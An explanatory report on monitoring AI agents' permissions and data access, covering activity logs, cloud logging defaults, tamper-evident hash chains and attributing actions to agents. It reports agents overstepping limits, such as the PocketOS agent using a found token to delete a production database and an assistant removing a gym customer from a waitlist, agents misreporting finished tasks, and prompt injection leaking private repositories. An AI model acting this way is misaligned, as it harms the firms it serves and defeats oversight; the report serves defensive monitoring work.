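# Monitoring what AI agents do with their permissions and with sensitive data

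## What permissions tell you and what activity logs tell you

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out with tools to complete a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail client, a file browser, or a program that runs database queries. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents more loosely, as systems that decide and act with limited human supervision. Under both definitions, an agent can send an email as well as draft it.

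People monitor an agent using its permissions, which list what it could do, and its activity log (also called an audit log), a time-stamped record of what it did. Much bad reasoning about agents comes from mistaking one for the other.

In an invented example, a firm with forty employees keeps its documents on a shared drive. It sets up an agent whose only job is to list the supplier contracts that expire this quarter. The drive also has a payroll folder containing a spreadsheet with everyone's salary and bank account number.

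To reach the drive, the agent needs a principal, which is the identity (person, service account or agent) under which a system records and authorises an action. The firm creates a service account, an account for a program, named contracts-bot. It could instead use delegated access, letting the agent act with the office manager's authority, but the drive's log might then carry only the office manager's name. The agent also needs a credential to show that it may use the account, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that software presents in place of a password). *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, for instance "read" on the contracts folder. Setting permissions folder by folder is tedious, so the firm lets contracts-bot read the whole drive.

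The agent's permissions show that it could open the payroll spreadsheet. Classification, the labelling of stored data by sensitivity, shows that the spreadsheet contains bank details. Only a log entry can show that the agent opened it, by recording that contracts-bot read that file on Tuesday at 14:12.

Strac's *AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), a guide from a company that sells monitoring tools, sensibly distinguishes between opening a sensitive file and sending its data outside. A log entry for a successful read supports the claim that the agent opened the file. To claim that the agent also sent the data outside, the firm using the agent would need evidence of what was sent and where it went.

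The firm also can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber describes agents that delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine. He advises logging every action at the system level, in a store the agent cannot alter, and checking the agent's summary against that log.

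### Required, granted, effective and exercised permissions

"What the agent may do" is an ambiguous phrase, and four different sets of permissions hide behind it.

| Set | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Required permissions | The permissions that the current task needs | Read the contracts folder |
| Granted permissions | The operations on resources that policy explicitly allows the agent | Read the whole drive, payroll folder included |
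| Effective permissions | Everything the agent can in fact do, including through inherited roles, found credentials and tool servers | Read the whole drive, and also edit salaries, because someone left the payroll system's password in a text file on the drive |
| Exercised permissions | The permissions that recorded activity shows the agent has used | Read eleven files in the contracts folder |

The granted set is the easiest to find, since an administrator can look it up. The required set is the hardest, because it depends on a judgement about the task. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of "skills" (packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do), notes that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. If the firm asks its agent tomorrow to check last month's salaries against the bank statement, the payroll spreadsheet becomes part of the required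 set, even though nobody has changed the agent or its permissions.

This matters because least privilege, the standard rule of access control, refers to the required set. Under this rule, which dates from the 1970s, every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job needs. Booth and colleagues ask, as an open question, how anyone can apply it to an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

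Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Its task is to summarise the open issues in a single repository, which needs only two tools, both read-only.

Most surprises come from an agent's effective permissions, meaning what it can actually do. An agent may inherit a role from a group its account belongs to, call a tool server (a program that uses its own credentials to perform operations for the agent), or come across a password. In April 2026, a coding agent was working on a task in staging, a rehearsal copy of a live system, for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the founder's account in VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted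 PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent hit a credential mismatch, found a token for the hosting company Railway in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume behind the live database. A review of only the permissions the company meant to give the agent for the staging task would have missed that route.

An agent's exercised permissions are the ones it used during a stated period. The period has to be stated because an agent that read eleven files this week may read a twelfth next week. The agent's permission gap is the set of effective permissions it did not exercise in that period, and it is usually large.

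### Two false inferences

An agent's permission to read a file doesn't show that the agent read it. The two are easy to confuse on a dashboard that lists "agents with access to payroll data" in red. If the firm treated every file within the agent's reach as one it had read, it would have to tell forty people that a machine had been through their bank details, when the agent had only opened eleven contracts. According to Strac, when a monitoring programme works this way, every agent with access looks like a culprit and the security team stops checking.

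If a search of the log for the payroll spreadsheet finds no entry under contracts-bot, that is evidence that the agent never opened the file only if opening it would have left an entry there. Many systems do not record reads by default, or discard the records after some weeks, and when an agent uses another account's credential, its activity is logged under that account. A simple partial check is to open the spreadsheet through the same route and see whether an entry appears. If none does, the correct finding is that it is unknown whether the agent opened the file.

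The permissions page shows an agent's current permissions, but administrators usually need to know what they were at an earlier time. According to an article in Infosecurity Magazine, a least-privilege policy does not prove that the agent had least privilege at the moment of an incident. To reconstruct the incident, the firm needs a history of the agent's permissions as well as a history of its actions.

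One sound inference from the log to the permissions is that the agent was able to do whatever it did. So a reliable log entry for an action outside the granted set shows that the effective set includes that action. If contracts-bot had changed a salary, the firm would learn that a route to the payroll system existed, even if it didn't yet know that the route was a password in a text file.

### Data activity monitoring and its neighbours

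People worried about the misuse of legitimate access long before AI agents existed. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's report, started from audit records that were kept mainly for billing and accounting. It argued that better access controls would increase the need for such records, because they would be virtually the only means of detecting actions that were "authorized but excessive". It also acknowledged that no satisfactory statistical method would catch a user who extracted two records too many. Lunt (1988), in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, called auditing the last line of defence because no combination of technologies can stop legitimate users from abusing their authority.

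An auditor can search activity logs by person or by object. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, an American government manual, recommends that a system support both, so that an auditor can find, for example, every time John logged in or every time anyone opened the nuclear reactor file. Data activity monitoring gives both approaches equal weight. It records and analyses who reads, copies, shares, changes or deletes which data.

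It grew out of database activity monitoring, a term Rich Mogull coined at the research firm Gartner, according to *Understanding and Selecting Database Security Platforms* (Lane, 2012). Mogull's *Understanding and Selecting a Database Activity Monitoring Solution*, a paper that five sellers of such tools sponsored, describes the tools' distinguishing features. They captured every command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, at or near the time it ran, including commands from database administrators. They kept the record outside the database so administrators could not tamper with it, and raised alerts when a command broke a rule. One sample rule raised an alert whenever an administrator's query on a credit card column returned more than five results.

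Administrators were a difficult case because their job requires very broad access. *Ten Database Activities Enterprises Need to Monitor*, a Gartner note (Wheatman, 2010), gives the example of an administrator who looks up colleagues' salaries in the payroll system. Wheatman reports that auditors were asking who had access to sensitive information and what those people did with it, and the same two questions now apply to AI agents. Auditors also created much of the demand for monitoring tools. By Mogull's account, most buyers wanted the tools to satisfy rules on financial reporting and payment cards, and security for its own sake was a distant third.

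The technique then spread beyond databases. *Understanding and Selecting DAM 2.0* (Lane, 2011) describes products that treated a file read like a database query and extended monitoring to document-sharing systems such as SharePoint. BigID's current product page, *Data Activity Monitoring*, describes monitoring of cloud storage and file shares, and lists AI agents among the identities to monitor.

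Three other practices overlap with it, and the payroll spreadsheet helps to separate them.

Access control decides beforehand whether an account can use a resource. When contracts-bot requests the spreadsheet, the drive checks the account's permissions and correctly allows the request. Monitoring then records what the account does with that access. The two overlap slightly in practice because, as Mogull acknowledges, some monitoring products can also block a command.

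Data loss prevention tools focus on content leaving the organisation. One might stop an email containing forty bank account numbers. If an agent read the spreadsheet holding those numbers and then deleted it, the tool would have nothing to inspect, because no data went out. Some definitions are wider, such as the one in Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, which cites NIST and includes unauthorised use as well as transmission.

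Developers use engineering observability to check whether an agent works. They look at response times, running costs and the share of tool calls that succeed. If contracts-bot opens the payroll spreadsheet in 200 milliseconds without an error, the call counts as healthy. Strac, which has an obvious stake in the matter, adds that these measurements exist only for agents whose builders set them up. That leaves out automations such as one connected by someone in sales.

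### Why agents sharpen the problem

A careless or dishonest administrator could do most of what an agent can do, but agents make such problems more common and leave less time to notice them.

Agents start with broad authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to their ability to improvise, which makes them valuable and tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and credentials at the outset. Another cause is that organisations traditionally gave people permissions by role, because nobody could rearrange an employee's access for every task, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) observes. An agent that takes over a role's permissions gets all of them. Asking users to approve each step is only a limited safeguard. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, the company behind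 the Claude models, whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Many of those approvals were surely right, but one would also expect a rate that high if users had stopped reading the prompts.

An agent can also do damage too quickly for a person reading its activity log to intervene. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups along with the database, and the outage that followed lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

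The harder problem is that an agent can misuse data without breaking any permission, and without anyone at the firm intending harm. It may make a mistake. If told to find expiring contracts, for example, contracts-bot might include employment contracts and search the payroll folder. Prompt injection may also cause misuse, when text the agent reads leads it to follow someone else's instructions. A supplier's contract could contain a line, in white type on a white page, telling the agent to copy the salary figures into its summary. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case on GitHub in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found, all within the permissions of the user's token.

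An agent may also pursue its goal in a way that nobody had in mind. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and had taken another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) connected the case with its earlier warning that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve an objective.

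*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss the risk created by a chain of them, because each may look harmless by itself. Suppose the firm later lets contracts-bot email suppliers about their renewals. Reading the drive looks reasonable for an agent that handles documents, and sending email looks reasonable for one that deals with suppliers. With both permissions, however, the agent could email the payroll spreadsheet to someone outside the firm.

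## Recording what an agent does

Suppose contracts-bot opens the payroll spreadsheet on Tuesday at 14:12. The model can't open files itself, so it writes a request for a tool called `read_file` and names the spreadsheet. The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its requests, passes this tool call to a tool gateway. The gateway is a server where the firm can record or stop the agent's tool calls. It forwards the call to the shared drive, which sends back the contents. The harness, the gateway, the drive and the computer running the harness can each keep a log.

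### One file read, four records

| Layer | Entry for the payroll read | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's trace | 14:12:03, task "list expiring contracts", step 7: model calls `read_file` on `payroll/salaries.xlsx`, tool returns 40 rows | Whoever runs the harness, and the agent itself if it can write to the folder that holds the trace |
| Tool gateway | 14:12:03, contracts-bot, `read_file`, `payroll/salaries.xlsx`, allowed | The gateway's administrators |
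| Device | 14:12:03, program `agent-runner` connects to the drive's address | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| Drive | 14:12:04, contracts-bot, file read, `salaries.xlsx`, success | The drive's provider; the firm's administrators may also be able to switch recording off |

Of these records, only the trace contains the task and the steps leading up to the read, so an investigator needs it to work out why the agent opened payroll. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), traces can hold instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, memory operations and final answers.

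However, a trace shows only what the harness recorded. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, unmodified and compared its traces with a separate record of the traffic between harness and model. When the model asked for several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply, requested a single call, and left both the reply and the refusal out of its trace. Such omissions affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, so the trace missed no file access, but an investigator would want to know what the agent had tried to do. Across 365 unaltered traces from five harnesses, *Hearsay* found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

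A gateway's log entry proves that a request for the spreadsheet arrived and records whether the gateway allowed it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a log, with a row for every tool decision, stored on a separate machine from the agent. The gateway can't record traffic that bypasses it, such as when the agent finds the payroll password and connects straight to the payroll system. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a much more detailed log format but still list unlogged side channels as an open problem.

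Monitoring software on the device can catch some of that traffic because it records which programs started and which addresses they connected to, but it usually can't tell which file came back over an encrypted connection. If the agent runs on its vendor's servers, the firm's computers may hold no record of it beyond the browser session in which someone gave it the task. Microsoft's paid auditing covers part of this gap. It can log employees' use of other companies' AI applications, detected through the network or the browser.

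The drive's log is the best evidence that the read happened, since the drive served the file and could log the request whichever route it took. But the entry gives an account name and no task, and several agents or people may share the account (see the next section). The log also covers only reads from the drive itself. If the harness saved a local copy and the agent read that copy ten more times, the drive's log would still have one entry.

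Records that agree are more convincing when different systems wrote them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented case in which an agent emails a document. The agent's log cites an approval. The log of the authorisation server, which issues approvals, shows that a person approved that recipient and that file three seconds before the agent's entry. The mail gateway's log shows that a matching file was delivered one second after the agent's entry. To fake this evidence, someone would have to alter logs maintained by three different teams.

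### Administrative actions and data events

Cloud providers keep two kinds of log. Administrative logs cover changes to how a system is set up, such as creating a storage area or giving an account access to it. Data-event logs cover reading, writing and deleting what is stored there. AWS calls the entries in data-event logs data events, Google calls the logs Data Access logs, and Microsoft Azure calls them resource logs.

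On all three platforms, administrative logging is on and data-event logging is mostly off until the customer enables it. AWS's *Logging data events* says the service does not log data events by default and charges extra for them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says Data Access logs are off by default because of their volume, except in its BigQuery database. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* says Azure collects resource logs only after an administrator sets this up. So if the payroll spreadsheet sat in ordinary cloud storage with default settings, the firm could find out who gave contracts-bot access to it, but not whether contracts-bot ever opened it.

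| Service | Administrative actions | Reads and writes of data | Cost and retention of the data-event records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | On by default | Off by default | Extra charge |
| Google Cloud | Always on, kept 400 days | Off by default, except BigQuery | Chargeable; the customer can set 1 to 3,650 days |
| Azure | On by default | Off by default | Depends on where the customer sends them |
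| Microsoft 365 | On by default | On by default; some events and details need a Premium licence | 180 days, or one year for the main services with Premium |

Retention can be much shorter for the records that matter most. Google Cloud keeps administrative logs for a fixed 400 days, but the default for Data Access logs has long been 30 days. In Microsoft 365, a record's expiry date depends on the licence and policy in force when the system recorded the event, so a firm that buys longer retention after an incident gets it only for later events. A later section covers what the law requires firms to keep.

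Logging of the agent's own infrastructure is also often off by default. AWS treats calls to agents and tool gateways hosted on its Bedrock service as data events, which it doesn't log by default. Google Cloud's tool servers that use MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, write Data Access logs, which the customer has to enable. Azure counts fetching a password from a key vault as a data operation, so its default settings don't record it, although it is one of the most useful warnings that an agent is about to go beyond its task.

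Google Cloud also generates no audit logs for publicly available resources, partly to protect the identity of the people who visit them. If someone at the firm made the payroll folder public by mistake, the logs would not record reads of it when the firm most needed to count them.

Logging everything is expensive, and providers suggest logging selectively. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a guidance page, recommends logging data events for any storage that holds sensitive or business-critical data, which assumes the firm has classified its data. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* recommends enabling Data Access logs where possible, but suggests that customers can probably leave them out in development projects. Leaving them out looks riskier with agents, since the PocketOS deletion began with a task in staging.

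### The fields of a useful entry

An entry reading "contracts-bot used the drive" would be accurate and nearly worthless. An investigator needs roughly the following.

| Field | In the payroll example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Principal, agent version and session | contracts-bot, version 2.1, run 318 | Who or what acted? |
| Operation and its arguments | `read_file`, `payroll/salaries.xlsx` | What exactly did it do, and to what? |
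| Sensitivity label | Confidential, bank details | How much does it matter? |
| Authority | Standing permission on the whole drive, no approval | What allowed it? |
| Time | Tuesday, 14:12:03 | What came before and after? |
| Result | Success, 40 rows | Did it work? |
| Correlation identifier | The same call number in every log | Which entries describe the same action? |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran. The two can differ if a tool rewrites a request or a rule blocks it. It also records the documents the agent had read, the software versions in use and which agent delegated work to which. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because that reasoning varies between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

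Actual logs and draft standards fall short of this. Zhao and colleagues examine a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets internet standards. Its minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore satisfy the draft by showing that an agent had sent an email, without showing whether it went to a supplier or a journalist. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule-checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could only flag types of action that sounded risky.

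Named fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and looked for the safety check that had examined the resulting action. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a lookup on the relevant field returned just the correct one. An experienced investigator would have refined the text search, so the gap is probably smaller in practice, but having to refine searches is still a drawback during an incident.

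### Metadata or content

A metadata-only log describes an action, such as contracts-bot reading 40 rows of `salaries.xlsx`. A content log also keeps the prompt, the text the tool returned and the agent's reply, so here it would hold a second copy of 40 salaries and bank account numbers. Developers who open the content log to fix bugs could read them without any permission on the payroll folder, and the drive's log would not record it. A firm that stores content therefore has to classify the content log, restrict access to it and record who reads it, as it would for the original file.

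An investigator can't answer some questions from metadata alone. If a supplier's contract contained hidden instructions that sent contracts-bot to the payroll folder, the metadata would show a contract read followed by a payroll read. That is suspicious, but an honest mistake would leave the same record. To tell which happened, the investigator needs the text the agent read, and by then the supplier may have replaced the file.

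Shah and Kathrotia propose a compromise in which the log entry holds identifiers, labels, a hash of the content, and a pointer to the full text in a separate encrypted or access-controlled store. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. For sensitive identifiers they specify keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. With an ordinary hash, an attacker could identify something short, like a bank account number, by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. Their entries averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand entries.

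Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event under its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read nothing else. This works only while the operator cooperates, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can derive the keys to all the events in it.

Many developers will face this choice when they use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the traces that programmers use to debug software. Under the 2025 version of its conventions for generative AI, tracing tools leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in. That default is sensible for privacy, but a file's name is normally in the tool's arguments, so a firm should check whether its traces show which file the agent read or only that a tool called `read_file` ran.

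Shah and Kathrotia note that OpenTelemetry's AI traces record times, component roles and tool-call identifiers, but omit sensitivity labels and the number of times an agent has used an approval. They tested how well they could detect planted faults from different kinds of log, using 120 faulty runs and 120 normal ones. With OpenTelemetry traces, they detected 23% of the faults and wrongly flagged 35% of the normal runs. With their own format, they detected 98% of the faults and flagged no normal runs. They chose the kinds of fault that their format was designed to expose, so the result mostly confirms that faults are hard to detect when the log omits the fields that describe them.

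### The Copilot audit gap

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training and monitoring, was testing a product feature that relied on audit records from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Copilot sometimes read and summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had used the file. This could happen by accident, and a user could also cause it deliberately.

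Pistachio describes the log as empty in these cases, while Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. Either way, someone searching the log for that file would not have found the access.

When Copilot reads a file for a user, the audit log shows a Copilot interaction instead of the ordinary file-access event that would appear if the user had opened it. Korman thinks that is right, since the user didn't open the file directly. But it meant that the usual search for file-access events could not recover the missing name.

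Korman reported the flaw at once. Microsoft began trying to reproduce it on 7 July, and by 10 July Korman had noticed that Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish from the 18th. It rated the flaw "important" but declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, saying customers didn't need to do anything. On 14 August it told Korman it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the problem a year earlier.

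Microsoft's reasoning holds for the software, which it could update without its customers' help, but not for the old logs. A customer who had used Copilot before 18 August could no longer treat the absence of a log entry as evidence that Copilot had not accessed a file, but without a notice had no reason to doubt the logs. A hospital that relied on them to account for access to patients' files would have wanted to know that they might be incomplete.

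Office 365 IT Pros tested the fix and found that the audit record listed the files. According to Microsoft's current documentation, Copilot's records include every resource it accessed in responding to a request. Each resource is listed with its identifier, name, location, sensitivity label and type of access, along with whether the access succeeded and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in the resource. The record also includes the agent's name and version, and identifiers for the messages but not their text.

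The site Office 365 IT Pros found the full text of Copilot's responses in separate compliance records in the user's mailbox, along with a list of the files Copilot consulted. It also cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that such records could widen the search for documents in a lawsuit, because the other side may ask for every file Copilot consulted.

### Tamper-evident logs

The Copilot records were incomplete by accident. Someone with something to hide might also change a log afterwards, and a technique called hash chaining makes such changes detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. In aiAuthZ, for example, the calculation for the third entry is:

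hash 3 = SHA-256(hash 2, the number 3, the contents of entry 3)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes entry 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy inside entry 4. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple checking program that recalculates the chain from the first entry and reports the first mismatch.

To test how much tampering a checker could detect, Bindschaedler and colleagues built a synthetic log of 10,000 agent events and tampered with it at ten positions in each of four ways. With a hash chain alone, their checker detected every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last entry, because no later entry held its hash. When the researchers also grouped entries into batches of 100 and committed to a combined hash for each batch, the checker detected those changes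 too.

Forks, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people, were harder to detect. Each version is internally consistent, so neither the chain nor the batches revealed any of the ten forks. The checker detected all ten only after the team added anchoring, which means publishing the combined hashes somewhere the operator can't change, in this case a public blockchain. There were no false alarms in any of the tests. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that the recorder detected edited, deleted, reordered and forked records, which is true of the full system with anchoring but not of a hash chain by itself.

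The plain chain's high score also depends on the attacker being rather careless. Someone who controls the whole log can change entry 3 and recalculate every hash from there on, and the new chain will still verify. aiAuthZ acknowledges that only a comparison with a hash held outside the system reveals this. Even then, changes to entries made since the last anchor can go undetected. With batches of 100 and one event per second, that window lasts up to 100 seconds. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so it could fall entirely within the window.

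Overhead and price are poor reasons for leaving these protections out. The full system added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. A firm that trusts an outsider, such as its auditor, could give that outsider the hashes instead. Yet Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 71 works on agent traces and related subjects, found little reporting of tamper-evident traces. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

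aiAuthZ lets a firm erase personal data and keeps a record that the erasure took place. The chain still verifies afterwards because each row's hash is calculated from a fingerprint of the content, not from the stored content.

### Why a valid chain can still be incomplete

Hash chains protect entries only after they are written, so they do nothing about events that were never recorded or entries that were false from the start. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal. Their recorder guarantees the integrity of the events that reach it, but not that all events do.

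Dai and colleagues showed that a log's hash chain can verify even when the records in it are false. They gave a coding harness called aider a hash chain over its own log and then made it write false records. Aider left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that signing an agent's log cannot reveal what the agent left out of it. For example, one agent might send two approved emails and one unapproved email, and omit the unapproved one from its log. Another might send only the two approved emails. The two logs would be identical, including their signatures, so anyone relying on the log alone would have to reach the same verdict in both cases. But a person approved every email only in the second case, so the log cannot establish that claim. Disproving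 the claim takes only one reliable record of an email, provided the list of approvals is complete and has no approval for that email.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a trace has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 traces in one place and asked language models and people to spot the altered ones. Two of the models flagged 49% of the altered traces. A third flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered traces.

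Keeping a second record outside the harness did work. The team logged the traffic between harness and model there, then compared that log with the harness's own trace. Anything that appeared only in the outside log had been omitted from the trace, and anything that appeared only in the trace had been invented. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean traces. The outside log has to be recorded at a point the traffic must pass through, which is easier to arrange in a test environment than in an office where agents work through a dozen services.

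The services an agent uses can also keep a second record of its actions. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that each service issue a receipt for what the agent did there. An owner who finds no receipts still can't tell whether the agent did nothing or used services that don't issue them.

The forty-person firm could do a modest version of this by comparing the drive's log entries for contracts-bot with the `read_file` calls in the agent's trace. If the trace shows more reads than the drive's log, the drive may not be logging reads at all, or the trace may be wrong. If the drive's log shows more, the agent may have bypassed its harness, the harness may have dropped some entries, or a person may have logged in as contracts-bot.

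## Connecting an event to the right agent

Attribution means establishing which agent, session and person a logged event came from. A log entry can be accurate and still point to the wrong actor. When the shared drive receives a request, it checks the credential and logs the account it belongs to, but the credential doesn't show who or what presented it. If an employee copied contracts-bot's token to a laptop and opened the payroll spreadsheet from there, the drive would correctly log a read by the contracts-bot account, even though the agent wasn't involved.

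### What the service records in four arrangements

| Arrangement | Name in the service's log | What the log may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own account | The agent | The person who asked for the work |
| The agent uses delegated access | The user, sometimes with the application or agent | Whether the user or the agent acted |
| Several agents share a service role | The shared role | Which agent acted |
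| The agent operates a person's logged-in browser | The person | Any sign of an agent |

An agent with its own account is the easiest to find. Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system for businesses, has a field for the type of agent. But Microsoft warns that an agent's sign-ins may appear in any of Entra's four sign-in logs, because the agent can sign in with its own permissions or with a user's. The account name also doesn't identify who set the task. If anyone at the firm can give contracts-bot work, the drive's log won't show whether the office manager or an intern made the request that led it to payroll.

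Delegated access has the opposite weakness, since the log may show only the user's name. Some services avoid this by recording the agent as well. The security company Red Canary explains a sample Microsoft log entry in which an agent emailed a chief financial officer on a user's behalf. The entry has one field for the agent and another for the user.

Agents that share a role are harder to tell apart in a log, though an administrator has to set the role up only once. Suppose the firm adds an agent that prepares payslips and lets it log in as contracts-bot. The payslip agent's job includes opening the payroll spreadsheet, so Tuesday's entry could now equally be a routine payslip run or the contracts agent acting outside its job. The firm could search each agent's trace for the matching `read_file` call, or compare network addresses if the agents run on different machines. Separate accounts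 would make this unnecessary. Separate tokens may be enough on services that log a token identifier. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists one among the fields of an entry.

When an agent uses a browser in which the user is logged in, the service receives requests that look like the user's own. Amazon objected to this with Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction, which an appeals court overturned in August 2026. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that the court considered the agent "a tool, not a person" under the American anti-hacking law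 at issue, and found that the user was the one accessing Amazon's servers. A company investigating a leak still needs to know whether the user or the tool took the action that caused it.

Websites can try to recognise agents by their behaviour, with mixed results. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent* (2026) tested three kinds of classifier, which misclassified 30% to 39% of AI agents as human. Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had more success by measuring typing, scrolling and mouse movement on a purpose-built site. That method detected all seven agents tested, whereas a commercial bot detector from Cloudflare detected one. The test was small, with seven agents doing three set tasks, and an agent's developer could change how it types.

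### Making delegation visible

Much delegated access uses OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without knowing their password. The application receives an access token, which can include a client identifier for the registered application that requested it. GitHub's organisation log also has a field identifying the application, so an investigator can see that the activity came through that application rather than GitHub's own web pages.

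However, an application isn't always a single agent. Several agents may operate behind one client registration, as McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal to the IETF. In that case the client identifier, like a shared service role, doesn't show which agent acted.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe a more precise method in *RFC 8693*, the IETF standard for exchanging one token for another. They distinguish delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity, from impersonation, where the token gives no way to tell the agent from the user. To get a delegation token, the agent's software sends the authorisation server two tokens, one representing the user and one the agent. The server checks both and can issue a new token with the user in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field. If the software sends only the user's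 token, the result can only be impersonation.

The standard lets the authorisation server decide whether to name both parties in the token. If it does, the service that receives the token must also copy the `act` field into its log for the log to show both. A firm can check whether this happens by giving an agent a harmless task and reading the resulting log entry.

Some products have agent fields of their own. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes three useful ones:

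- `actor_is_agent` marks the actor as an AI agent.
- `agent_session_id` identifies the agent session that produced the event, if there was one.
- `user` names the person who initiated it.

When an agent proposes a code change, an administrator can use these fields to trace the change to the session and the person. GitHub tells administrators to find such events by filtering for Copilot, its own assistant. Another company's agent using a programmer's token may not trigger the same flag.

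Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, includes agent fields in some log records but not in others. *Invocable Action Event Type* lists the agent action, the agent's session and the user for each automated action. For reports, *ReportEventStream* includes identifiers for a bot, its session and its planner (the component that chooses an agent's steps), though any of them may be blank. *Report Export Event Type* includes the user, the network address and the login session, but no agent field. It also omits reports exported in two of the available formats, including one for Excel.

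### An export from a salesperson's browser

Suppose the forty-person firm keeps its customer list in Salesforce. On Thursday morning, someone or something uses the account of Priya, a salesperson, to export 4,200 customer records. Priya says she didn't export anything, but she uses an AI agent that can operate her browser. Suppose also that the firm has unusually good records.

| Record | Entry | What it supports |
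|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 11:04:10, Priya's account and session, office network address, report exported as CSV, 4,200 rows, agent fields blank | The export happened in her session |
| Device | Agent's program starts at 10:58 and stops at 11:09; browser saves `customers.csv` at 11:04:11 | The agent was running, and the file reached her laptop |
| Browser | Agent's action history shows a click on "Export" at 11:04:09, on the page for that report | The agent made the click |
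| Network | Laptop sends data to the agent's vendor at 11:04:05 and receives a reply at 11:04:08 | An instruction could have arrived just before the export |

The agent could still be responsible even though the agent fields are blank. Those fields are for Salesforce's own agents, and an outside program clicking through Priya's browser would probably leave them empty. If she had used Salesforce's built-in assistant, her conversation with it would have left better evidence, because Salesforce's *UiAgentInteractionEventLog* puts the agent, its session, the browser and the user in one record.

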